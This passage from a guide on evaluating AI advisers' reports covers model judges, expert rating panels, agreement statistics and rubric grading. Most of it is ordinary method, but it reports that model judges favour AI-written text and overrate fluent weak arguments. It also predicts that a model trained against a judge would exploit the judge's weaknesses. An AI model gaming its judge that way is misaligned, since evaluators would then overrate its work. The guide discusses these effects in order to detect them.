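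This measure ignores how high the ratings are. A judge that gave the three critiques 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would have an error of zero, even though it had rated two mediocre critiques as excellent. The measure is good enough for finding the best objection to the memo, but an evaluator who wants to know whether any of the objections is serious should also look at how high the ratings are.

### How closely the raters agreed

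To find out how far experts agree, Cooper and colleagues selected 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23. They first worked without seeing each other's ratings, then discussed and revised them in writing and in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours. Their instructions were to revise only because of points about the arguments, not simply because others disagreed.

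The table shows how far ratings were from the raters' final average. The distance is a weighted average of the differences on each dimension, with half the weight on the overall score. Each range runs from the closest rater to the farthest.

| Ratings | All 52 critiques | Critiques that all six rated |
|---|---|---|
| Raters, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Raters, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
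| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

The comparison slightly favours the humans, because each rater's own scores are part of the average. With four raters, someone who differs from the average of the other three by 0.08 differs from the average of all four by only 0.06. This effect is too small to explain the gap between the humans and GPT-5 on the full set. On the smaller set, the farthest rater's initial scores were almost as far from the final average as GPT-5's were.

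Much of the improvement may have been possible without a meeting. Before the discussion, the main rater, Emery Cooper, rechecked most of her ratings, and the distance between her ratings and the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best model judges' ratings, but felt that they helped little beyond the rechecking itself. An evaluator with a limited budget could therefore start by asking raters to recheck their own ratings.

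After discussion, the raters' scores were within 0.3 of each other on the vast majority of critiques they had strongly disagreed about. In one case, they largely agreed on a critique's strength despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. This fits the thesis, but the raters did not score every position's conclusion, so we can't tell from this exercise how much more they would have disagreed about conclusions.

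Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters found each other's reading of the text implausible. Differences of interpretation were also the most common obstacle in the rest of the dataset.

Another concerned an *intuition pump*, an imagined case meant to draw out the reader's intuition. The position is that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government had their legs removed at birth. According to the critique, it would be odd to say that the first is free to walk and the second isn't. The overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. Raters tried to consider what other people would find intuitive, but Cooper and colleagues accept that the raters' own intuitions still influenced them. People's intuitions also tend to match their conclusions, so disagreement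 about conclusions also affects how people rate such arguments.

The third was about whether a proponent of the position would already have considered the objection. The position is that the state should match every district to the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary, and the critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Anyone who proposes compulsory relocation presumably knows that it overrides people's choices. The ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, which could be the difference between ignoring an objection and changing a policy because of it.

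Most of the dataset had no such scrutiny. It has 2,140 ratings of 1,461 critiques, so at least 782 critiques have only one rating, and Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. She also rechecked the ratings where she disagreed most with the strongest model judges, which may have corrected real mistakes but could also make models look slightly better than they are. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have disagreed more about intuitions. A model that matches these ratings has learned the standards of a small group of researchers, and an evaluator should check whether the government's own experts share those standards.

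### Model scores from 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings get about half of the weighted comparisons wrong, so GPT-5 got roughly 23% wrong. The errors for o3-pro (0.083) and Claude Opus 4.1 (0.090) were too close to GPT-5's to tell whether GPT-5 was better. Older models did much worse, with 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.158 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

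Extra reasoning made little difference. When the researchers turned on "thinking" mode, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. They suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over.

Later models are better judges. In a small test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it reasoned step by step and 0.065 when it gave a rating straight away. The test used a different set of critiques from the 2025 ranking, so comparisons between the two are rough.

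According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score on the current leaderboard is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling of about 85 means that a perfect judge's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.85 with the experts' average. If random noise is the reason, it accounts for about 28% of the variation in that average (1 − 0.85²). The estimate comes from disagreement between raters, so it leaves out any mistakes they share.

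LMCA makes up most of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues calculate as

Index = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

ACCoRD is their test of consistency on conceptual questions. DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) is about *Newcomb-like problems*, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what someone has predicted or what similar agents, such as copies of it, will do. In Newcomb's original problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both.

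The scored part of DTBench avoids that dispute by using 407 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. Random guessing would get 40% of them right, according to Epoch AI. Another 130 questions ask about models' own attitudes, such as whether they would take one box, and don't count towards the score. The score therefore measures whether a model understands the theory well enough to reason about such cases. DTBench has little room left to separate the best models, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly.

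The ceiling for the whole index is about 91, because the ceilings are about 85 for LMCA and 100 for the other two. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6, give or take 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate in about a year.

An evaluator choosing a model judge should look at the separate scores. A model with 60 on LMCA, 90 on ACCoRD and 98 on DTBench would have an index of 73.6, and so would one with 70, 60 and 98, but the second would be the better choice for rating arguments.

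The index also doesn't measure how well a model writes arguments, which is most of an adviser's job. LMCA can help measure this by having one model write a new critique of a position and a second model rate it after seeing the rubric and the existing critiques with their expert ratings. Cooper and colleagues report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate. Other researchers use LMCA to look for side effects of training. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models to avoid risking their resources and found that the models' conceptual reasoning stayed largely the same.

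### A judge trained on expert ratings

Researchers can also use expert ratings to train a judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to do this with Qwen 3.6-27B, a model much smaller than the leading ones. Model judges usually write out their reasoning before giving a rating, and their ratings vary from run to run, so researchers have to average several. Training a judge to reason better before it rates would also require experts to write ideal reasoning for each critique, which takes far more work than rating the critique.

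The researchers avoided both problems by having Qwen immediately give a single digit from 0 to 9. They averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, so the same critique always gets the same rating. If the model gives 75% to 8 and 25% to 4, for example, its rating is 7.

During training, the target was a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so the penalty was smaller for a near miss than for a large one. If the target had been based only on the average, the model could have matched a middling rating by splitting its probability between 0 and 9.

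The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five ways. The trained judge had a lower ranking error than the original model on all five test sets, and it closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. On one test set, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data, and to 0.053 in a separate run with twelve passes.

Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques. The table covers the critiques in one test set that the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

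| Weak critiques | Number | Original model's average rating | Original model rated 0.9 or more | Trained model rated 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human-written | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

These figures suggest that an untrained model may overrate an AI adviser's weak arguments. The original model gave top marks to nearly a third of the weak AI-written critiques, perhaps because it mistook fluent, confident writing for good reasoning. But model judges had been used to choose the AI-written critiques, including some that those judges had overrated, so ordinary AI writing might fool a judge less often.

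Style could also explain the improvement, because writing style in LMCA predicts which critiques are likely to be strong. To test this, the researchers had the trained judge rate reworded critiques, and it kept its advantage over the original model. The results were less clear for Mandarin translations, where the trained judge did worse than the original model on two of the five test sets. Longer training greatly improved its Mandarin results on the one test set where the researchers tried it.

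This rules out mere memorisation of the wording of the training examples, but the judge could still be relying on cues that rewording doesn't change, such as the number of points a critique makes. A harder test would use good critiques written by AI and bad ones written by the experts. The judge may also have learned the personal standards of the main rater, who rated nearly all the critiques in LMCA, and rewording wouldn't detect that. The researchers expect that a model trained to score well with such a judge would find ways to exploit its weaknesses.

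### Rating a critique of the memo

The memo's third argument for building is that chips and grid connections take years to obtain, so a government that waits for the limits to tighten will be too late. Suppose a critic replies: "The government could reserve a grid connection now and decide later whether to build. Waiting would then not make it too late." An evaluator might rate this critique as follows:

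| Dimension | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | If waiting didn't make the government too late, the argument would collapse |
| Strength | 0.4 | A reservation shortens the wait for the grid but not for the chips |
| Correctness | 0.8 | The grid operator probably takes reservations, but nobody has checked, and the last sentence claims too much |
| Clarity | 1 | The proposal is specific |
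| Dead weight | 0 | Every sentence contributes |
| Single issue | 1 | It makes one point |
| Overall | 0.45 | The product is 0.4, and the critic has found an option that the memo missed |

A second rater might read "waits" as "does nothing" and object that reserving a connection is no longer waiting. Then the critique barely affects the argument. But the memo's third option is to wait two years before deciding, which is compatible with making a reservation, so the first reading is more plausible. Under the rubric, the rater should still lower the strength a little if the second reading is plausible too. The evaluator could avoid the problem by giving raters the whole memo instead of one sentence from it.

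The objection that renting is cheaper would get a centrality of 0, because this argument is about timing, not cost. The objection might still be decisive for the government, but it belongs in a critique of the whole recommendation.

The product of 0.4 means the argument loses about 40% of the support it gave to building. If it had raised an official's confidence in building from 50% to 60%, the critique should bring that down to 56%. The critique doesn't affect the arguments about security and skills, so even a perfect refutation of this argument would not show that the government should rent or wait.

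Ratings of separate arguments are also hard to combine. Suppose another critique of the same argument also has a product of 0.4. If the two critiques are independent, together they refute 64% of the argument (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), but if the second only restates the first, the total is still 40%. LMCA rates each critique separately, and those ratings don't measure how much the critiques overlap.

A highly rated critique may still have a good reply. For example, one critique in the dataset relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find this view compelling at first, but there are serious arguments against it, and the raters sometimes disagreed about how much those arguments should count.

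Cooper and colleagues claim that rating arguments helps people make progress on conclusions, because people normally reach philosophical conclusions by considering arguments. Neither this fact nor agreement between raters can show that those conclusions are right.

Rating the adviser's arguments also can't reveal any that the adviser left out, so the evaluator should ask other models and people for the strongest critiques of all three options and rate those alongside the adviser's arguments.

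## Running a panel of expert raters

Once the memo's arguments have been rated separately, evaluators still need a judgment of the recommendation as a whole, and they usually ask a panel of experts for it. But experts who read such work quickly and alone may agree little more often than they would by chance.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and used the scores to infer which of two proposals each researcher preferred. At first, these preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. The figure was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion.

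### The procedure

1. Choose at least four raters who know the subject and have no stake in the result.
2. Remove anything that reveals who or what wrote each piece.
3. Have each rater score every piece alone, give reasons and state a level of confidence.
4. Put the raters in pairs to discuss their disagreements.
5. Have each rater score again, without having to agree with their partner.
6. Set aside low-confidence judgements and near-ties, using a rule fixed in advance.
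7. Compare the remaining judgements with those of raters who took no part in that discussion.

In TASTE, four researchers judged each set of three proposals answering the same research question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5, where 1 meant typical language-model output, 3 meant the level of a trainee researcher and 5 meant the level of an experienced full-time researcher. These descriptions help raters use the numbers in the same way. For every five sets, researchers spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes with a partner, or about 10 minutes per proposal. At that rate, the exercise took about 90 hours of researchers' time.

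### Choosing raters and hiding the source

The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, but sometimes rated proposals outside their own specialism. Baig and colleagues recommend matching raters more closely to the subject. For the memo, the panel needs people who know about export limits, computing centres or public finance. It needs at least two from each field, because a disagreement between an economist and an engineer doesn't show whether either is a reliable judge of their own subject.

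Removing the author's name is often enough to hide the source from human raters. Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for a research programme, and nobody noticed. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last.

Model judges can favor AI-written text when human reviewers do not. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave AI-written and human-written research proposals similar scores, around 3.5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI-written ones an average of 4.47 and the human-written ones 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 showed nearly the same gap. Both models scored ChatGPT's proposals highest, so they apparently preferred AI-style writing in general rather than their own work. A government that asked a model to compare an AI-written memo with one written by officials could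 get a similarly biased result.

### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

*Cohen's kappa* corrects the raw agreement between two raters for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the raw agreement and C is the agreement expected if both raters kept their usual mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

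Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, can lower the agreement figure substantially. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Those figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees accepting a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the raw agreement of 75% gives a kappa of only about 0.33.

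Raw agreement was only slightly higher, at 80%, in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026). Two experts judged which of two proposals would have more impact, with ties allowed, and agreed on 12 of 15 comparisons. But they would have agreed by chance only about 47% of the time, so kappa was 0.625.

Kappa also depends on how fine a distinction raters have to make. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two reviewers checked findings that an AI agent had collected about the impact of research. Kappa was 0.43 for whether a finding was usable, but 0.35 when they also had to distinguish findings that needed editing from those that didn't. An evaluator should therefore measure agreement on the distinction that matters for the decision. For the memo, this might be whether ministers can rely on it rather than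 whether it deserves a 3 or a 4.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items instead of differences between raters. It is usually between 0 and 1 but can be negative in small samples. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) reports a value of −0.15 for two experts' ratings of overall quality. The experts differed from each other by 0.67 points on average, while the two kinds of AI system they were comparing differed by only 0.39 points, so the scores are too noisy to show which system is better.

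Experts often agree only weakly when they judge research ideas. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalysed expert ratings of 98 ideas, most of which had two or three raters. It repeatedly split each idea's raters into two groups at random. The groups' average scores correlated at 0.262 for novelty and 0.123 for feasibility.

Agreement can also understate accuracy. If two raters each pick the better proposal 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If they tend to make the same mistakes, agreement can overstate their accuracy.

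### How discussion affects accuracy and conformity

Discussion can clear up simple mistakes and confusion, often in a minute. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' conversations and had a model classify the main causes of 129 disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work.

Other disagreements were more fundamental. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently. One partner may persuade the other with good evidence, but may also prevail by being more senior or more stubborn.

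An evaluator who looks only at the scores within each pair can't tell persuasion from conformity. Suppose the raters in one pair give the memo 5 and 2, and those in another give it 4 and 1. After discussion, the first pair settles on 5 and the second on 1. Discussion seems to have succeeded within each pair, where the gap fell from 3 points to 0, but the average gap between members of different pairs doubled from 2 points to 4.

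Something similar happens in real panels. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* describes earlier studies in which two groups discussed the same submission separately. Agreement rose within each group, but agreement between the groups did not rise and often fell. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites studies of grant panels in which discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. In the European Union programme it examined, raters already agreed closely before they met, possibly because the proposals were generally strong. Discussion also tends to change few decisions. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that it moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

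This is why the procedure compares raters with people outside their discussion. The raters in the LMCA validation exercise drew closer together too, but the comparison there was with the group's own average. In TASTE, each researcher's preferences are compared with those of the two researchers in the other pair:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
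|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not increase agreement, which fell from 53% to 49% across all judgements. Agreement rose to 68% only when Baig and colleagues also discarded judgements made with weak or medium confidence. Discussion may have helped researchers recognise which of their judgements to trust, but the evidence is limited. There were 76 strong-confidence comparisons before discussion and 65 after, and chance alone would produce a gap in agreement of at least 9 points about a quarter of the time.

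Baig and colleagues also tested averaging partners' initial scores without a discussion. This gave 57% agreement, no better than the 59% for confident researchers on their own. So if the improvement after discussion is real, it came from what the partners told each other and not just from combining two opinions.

### What filtering leaves out

To build their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence judgements made after the discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Requiring this larger gap raised agreement from 64% to 79% for proposals that answered different questions. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 remaining pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals.

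They estimate that experienced researchers would prefer the same proposal as the researcher who supplied the answer in 77% of these pairs. The estimate varies between 70% and 82% depending on which pairs the limit removes. It also mixes scores from different people, because often no single outside researcher had rated both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one had, agreement was 83%.

Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers (38 and 27), and four supplied none. A model could therefore score well by learning the tastes of those two researchers.

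The filters also removed most of the difficult material. The benchmark excludes the other 85 proposals, close calls, and ideas that left the experts unsure, which could easily include original ones. On the figures used earlier, building and renting differ by only £20 million in expected cost, so the government's main question is a close call. A panel that filtered its judgements in the same way might report excellent agreement while dropping the question ministers had asked. The evaluator should report how many judgements the filters removed and give the results with and without filtering.

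### What 92 pairs can show

The margin of error on a percentage score is roughly

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true score and n is the number of independent pairs. For a model that guesses, p is 0.5, and 92 pairs give a margin of about 10 percentage points. A guessing model would therefore usually score between 40% and 60%.

All 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested scored between 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 came first with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Claude Opus 5, which leads the Conceptual Reasoning Index, scored 51%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% roughly half the time. The ranking is therefore very weak evidence of which model is the best judge. The true margins of error are also wider than those the formula gives, because many pairs share a proposal.

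There is somewhat better evidence that Fable 5 has some skill. With more reasoning, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a separate test where it scored one proposal at a time. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate is also too large to dismiss as chance. But a model could score above 77%. If the researchers were equally accurate and their errors were independent, 77% agreement would mean each was right about 87% of the time, and a perfect model would match their answers at that same rate.

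Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. A margin of 5 points requires about 384 pairs, and a margin of 3 points requires more than 1,000. TASTE took roughly an hour of expert time for each pair that passed its filters, so at that rate a 3-point margin would take roughly 1,000 hours.

Baig and colleagues found two biases that help explain the low scores, one of which is sensitivity to the order of the proposals. Swapping the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points on average, but only about 4 points for Fable 5, no more than when it repeated the task in the same order. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower, even though the benchmark averages each model's answers over both orders.

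Models also gave too much weight to the research question that had prompted the proposals. Researchers and models had the same instructions to judge the quality of the ideas, not how well they answered the question. But when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well they did so. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but an evaluator can easily run the same test on a model judge by hiding the government's question.

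Comparing the models with the researchers isn't entirely fair. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers could talk to a partner and revise their scores, while the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter argued that 10 minutes per proposal is too little to form a considered opinion, and that the models, which used little reasoning and couldn't search the web, were also performing below their best.

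### Intelligence reports and the value of more raters

US intelligence agencies have long experience of judging analysis whose conclusions they often can't check. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, the US government adopted written standards for analysis. These include describing sources, expressing uncertainty, considering alternatives and arguing clearly. ODNI's *ICD 203*, a directive from the office that oversees the agencies, makes the standards the basis for regular reviews of the agencies' reports. Reviewers grade a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for each standard, according to the National Intelligence University (2024).

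Under the official guidance described in *The ODNI rating scale issues abound* (van Gelder, 2019), two people rate each report, discuss it and agree on a score, and a third checks the result. All three are supposed to explain their ratings in writing. An agency that copies this process should also keep the two raters' original scores, because the agreed score doesn't show how far they differed.

In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested how consistently people apply the standards. In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students read the official rating scale and then scored 27 practice reports, with three students scoring each report. In the second, 36 different students first spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on scores for a sample report. The table shows the intraclass correlation for the average of three raters and how closely the students' scores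 matched those of experienced evaluators.

| Preparation | Intraclass correlation | Correlation with experienced evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the scale | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Reading the scale and 45 minutes of group practice | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Less than an hour of practice may therefore make a panel much more useful, but the intraclass correlation in the second experiment comes from only ten reports and could plausibly be anywhere from below zero to 0.89. The researchers had also chosen the reports on which raters had agreed least in the first experiment, so some improvement was likely even without practice. Students who practised together then rated the same report, so they may have picked up one another's habits, though that alone wouldn't explain why their scores also moved closer to those of outside evaluators.

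With practice, students agreed more about how well a report expressed uncertainty and considered alternatives, but they still disagreed substantially about its sources, its logic and the accuracy of its judgements. Those last three standards may be the most important for the memo.

Marcoci and colleagues conclude that nobody should assess a report alone. The benefit of adding raters follows from the *Spearman–Brown formula*:

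Rₖ = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater's scores and Rₖ is the reliability of the average of k raters. The reliability of 0.61 for three trained students implies about 0.34 for one. Grant reviewers can be even less reliable. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites reliabilities of 0.19 to 0.23 for single reviewers, although another study found 0.80.

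| Number of raters | Reliability if one rater has 0.20 | Reliability if one rater has 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The first few raters add the most. The formula assumes that raters err independently, so it doesn't apply to mistakes they share.

### One expert who knows the question well

An evaluator can use one person who has already spent months on the same question instead of many quick readers. Kirgis and colleagues tried this with two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. They gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

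Both of the agent's papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering without help, but it abandoned its most promising ideas after small, weak tests and drew broad conclusions from those tests. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model and concluded from their failure that no such signal could work. Someone who had worked on the problem was well placed to notice that leap, which a reader with 10 minutes might have missed.

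This method avoids some weaknesses of a quick panel but has others. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken. Each review took days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two questions, which is too few to estimate how often agents fail. They repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same faults, which makes it less likely that the problem was specific to one model. Several AI reviewers had also criticised the drafts, often for the same reasons as the humans. But the test included no good paper, so nobody can tell whether those reviewers recognised quality or rejected everything.

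The government could do something similar if its officials had completed an unpublished study of the computing decision. The officials could give the adviser the same question and grade its memo in detail. They should write down their criteria before reading the memo, so that they are less likely to mark it down merely for disagreeing with them.

### A panel for the memo

Suppose the memo is 3,000 words long. One score for one memo would be hard to interpret, so the evaluator adds four more memos on the same question, two from other AI systems and two from officials. All five are in the same format and without names. There are eight raters, two each from export policy, computing infrastructure, public finance and national security. Each works with a partner from a different field, so the two raters from each field are in different pairs.

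TASTE's proposals were about 250 words long and took 10 minutes each to assess, including discussion. At the same pace, a 3,000-word memo would take two hours. Five memos and an hour of practice would take each rater 11 hours, or 88 hours for a panel of eight. At an assumed rate of £100 an hour, the panel would cost £8,800, against the £300 million extra cost of building. Even doubling the reading time would be affordable. Finding eight qualified people with no interest in the outcome could be much harder than paying them.

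The table above suggests that the average of eight raters' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.67 to 0.81. Five memos are too few to check that estimate, but the evaluator can see whether the four pairs of raters choose the same memo as the best. If the pairs chose at random, all four would agree less than 1% of the time, but at least three would agree about 14% of the time, so three matching choices are only weak evidence that the memo is better than the others.

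Deciding which of two advisers is generally better would cost far more. As calculated earlier, it takes about 150 independent comparisons to distinguish a 60% success rate from a coin toss. With two memos per comparison and three raters, that comes to 1,800 hours, or £180,000.

Replacing some raters with a model might save money, but a model's scores are safer as a second opinion, reported separately from the panel's. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1's scores for research proposals differed from the human panel's average by 0.48 points on average, compared with 0.57 for individual reviewers. GPT-4.1 had the smallest error of the models, but Claude Sonnet's ranking of the proposals was closest to the panel's, with a correlation of 0.46. Sonnet's scores were still 0.83 points too low on average.

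If the pairs disagree about the memo, their written reasons matter more than the average score. The reasons can show whether they disagree about a fact they can look up, such as how long a grid connection takes, or about a question for ministers, such as how much the country should pay for security of supply.

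## Grading research reports with rubrics

The panel described above would need 88 hours to judge five memos and another 88 hours for the next five. Instead, experts can write down once what a good memo should contain, and a model can check every memo against that list, called a *rubric*. The LMCA rubric has the same seven dimensions for every critique, but many rubrics for reports list what an answer to one question should include. Researchers use these rubrics mainly to grade *deep research* systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. A model can grade enough reports this way that developers also use the scores to train models.

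### From criteria to a score

A good criterion covers one thing and includes everything the judge needs to decide. Experts wrote the 4,014 pass-or-fail criteria in *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which cover 203 research tasks from everyday life and work. The experts had to specify dates, units and acceptable ranges, and include the verified figure so that the judge didn't have to look it up. Under these rules, "The memo is accurate about spending" would have to become something like "The memo states that public bodies spent £60 million on rented computing last year, within £1 million."

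Published rubrics also contain criteria that nobody can apply consistently. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) took criteria from existing benchmarks and discarded about 6% of them as ambiguous or unverifiable (*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*). For example, a judge can't tell whether a report has the latest information unless the criterion specifies a date.

The experts also give each criterion a weight for its importance, and a negative weight if it describes an error. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present open-source software that combines the verdicts as follows:

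Score = (Σ wᵢ × vᵢ) / W₊

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the report does what the criterion describes and 0 if it doesn't. W₊ is the sum of the positive weights. The software raises any negative result to 0.

A short rubric for the memo might look like this, assuming the published accounts confirm the spending figure:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
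| Recommends one option and ranks the other two | 3 | Met | 3 |
| Compares the ten-year costs of building and renting | 3 | Not met | 0 |
| Gives a probability that renters lose access | 2 | Met | 2 |
| States last year's spending on rented computing as £60 million, within £1 million | 1 | Met | 1 |
| Explains why waiting would make it too late to build | 1 | Met | 1 |
| Error: gives probabilities that contradict each other | −2 | Met | −2 |

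The positive weights add up to 10 and the memo earns 5 points, so it scores 0.50. Without the contradiction it would score 0.70. The score also depends on the weights. If the cost comparison had a weight of 1 instead of 3, the same memo would score 5/8, or 0.63.

The evaluator must also decide how to score a criterion when the judge can't reach a verdict on it. If the accounts were unavailable, counting the spending criterion as failed would give the memo a score of 4/10, or 0.40. Leaving it out, as Autorubric does by default, would give 4/9, or 0.44.

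Some rubrics allow partial credit, for example half the points for a memo that gives the cost of building but not of renting. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) uses three levels to allow this. But grades with more levels are harder to get right. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on 100 chatbot conversations, using reference grades that a language model had written. On graded criteria such as helpfulness, the judge matched the reference grade exactly 38–58% of the time and was within one step 85–93% of the time.

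### Who writes the criteria

Expert rubrics take a lot of work. LIFESEARCH required more than 4,500 hours of human labour, or about 22 hours per task. At the £100 an hour assumed for the panel, a rubric for the government's question would cost about £2,200. The evaluator could reuse it for every memo on that question but would need a new one for the next question. Asking experts to correct a model's draft would be quicker, but they might overlook anything the model left out. To avoid this, people wrote all 2,593 criteria in *ResearchRubrics*, about 26 per task.

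A fixed rubric takes less work per question because it can be reused. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had experts write 101 items that apply to any research report, covering matters such as scope, reasoning and structure. For each of 50 tasks, an expert also wrote guidance on what an adequate report should contain. The researchers then tested how much each part helped five model judges agree with experts on 45 reports. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how well the model judges agree with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

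| Instructions to the judges | Correlation with experts | Pairs ranked as experts did | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate overall quality | 0.63 | 68% | 0.46 |
| Add general dimensions | 0.66 | 77% | 0.32 |
| Add the 101 items | 0.64 | 76% | 0.33 |
| Add expert guidance for the task | 0.73 | 84% | 0.55 |
| For comparison: two experts | 0.81 | 79% | |

Adding the detailed checklist to the general dimensions produced a measurable improvement only when the judges also received guidance about the subject. However, the researchers adapted their tasks from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions with known answers, and the experts wrote the guidance after seeing those answers. Nobody has an answer to the government's question, so guidance for it would contain more opinion and might help less.

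Models can also write the whole rubric. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested a benchmark of computer science questions for which Claude Opus 4 lists the points a good answer needs. A report's score is the average of four measures: the share of those points it covers, how much of it is relevant, how many of its claims have adequate citations, and how many of its citations support their claims. Five experts compared 600 pairs of reports, with two experts judging each pair and ties allowed. The benchmark's score matched an expert's preference 51.6% of the time, and the experts matched each other 55.0% of the time. Coverage of the model-written points alone matched an expert's preference 47.3% of the time.

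In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) automated the process on a much larger scale. Claude Opus 4.8 selected linked subjects from Wikipedia, wrote 144 research questions about them and turned each link into a criterion. A typical criterion is whether the report covers the relationship between two subjects. This produced 44,102 criteria, about 306 per question.

Claude Opus 5 came first on this benchmark, which a Claude model had helped to build. To test for favouritism, the researchers had Kimi K2.6 rebuild ten cases. Claude Opus 5 still led the four models they compared, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 0.87 to 0.34 standard deviations. Ten cases are too few to measure the bias precisely, but the government should avoid using a rubric written by the model that advises it or by a closely related model.

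### How accurately model judges apply criteria

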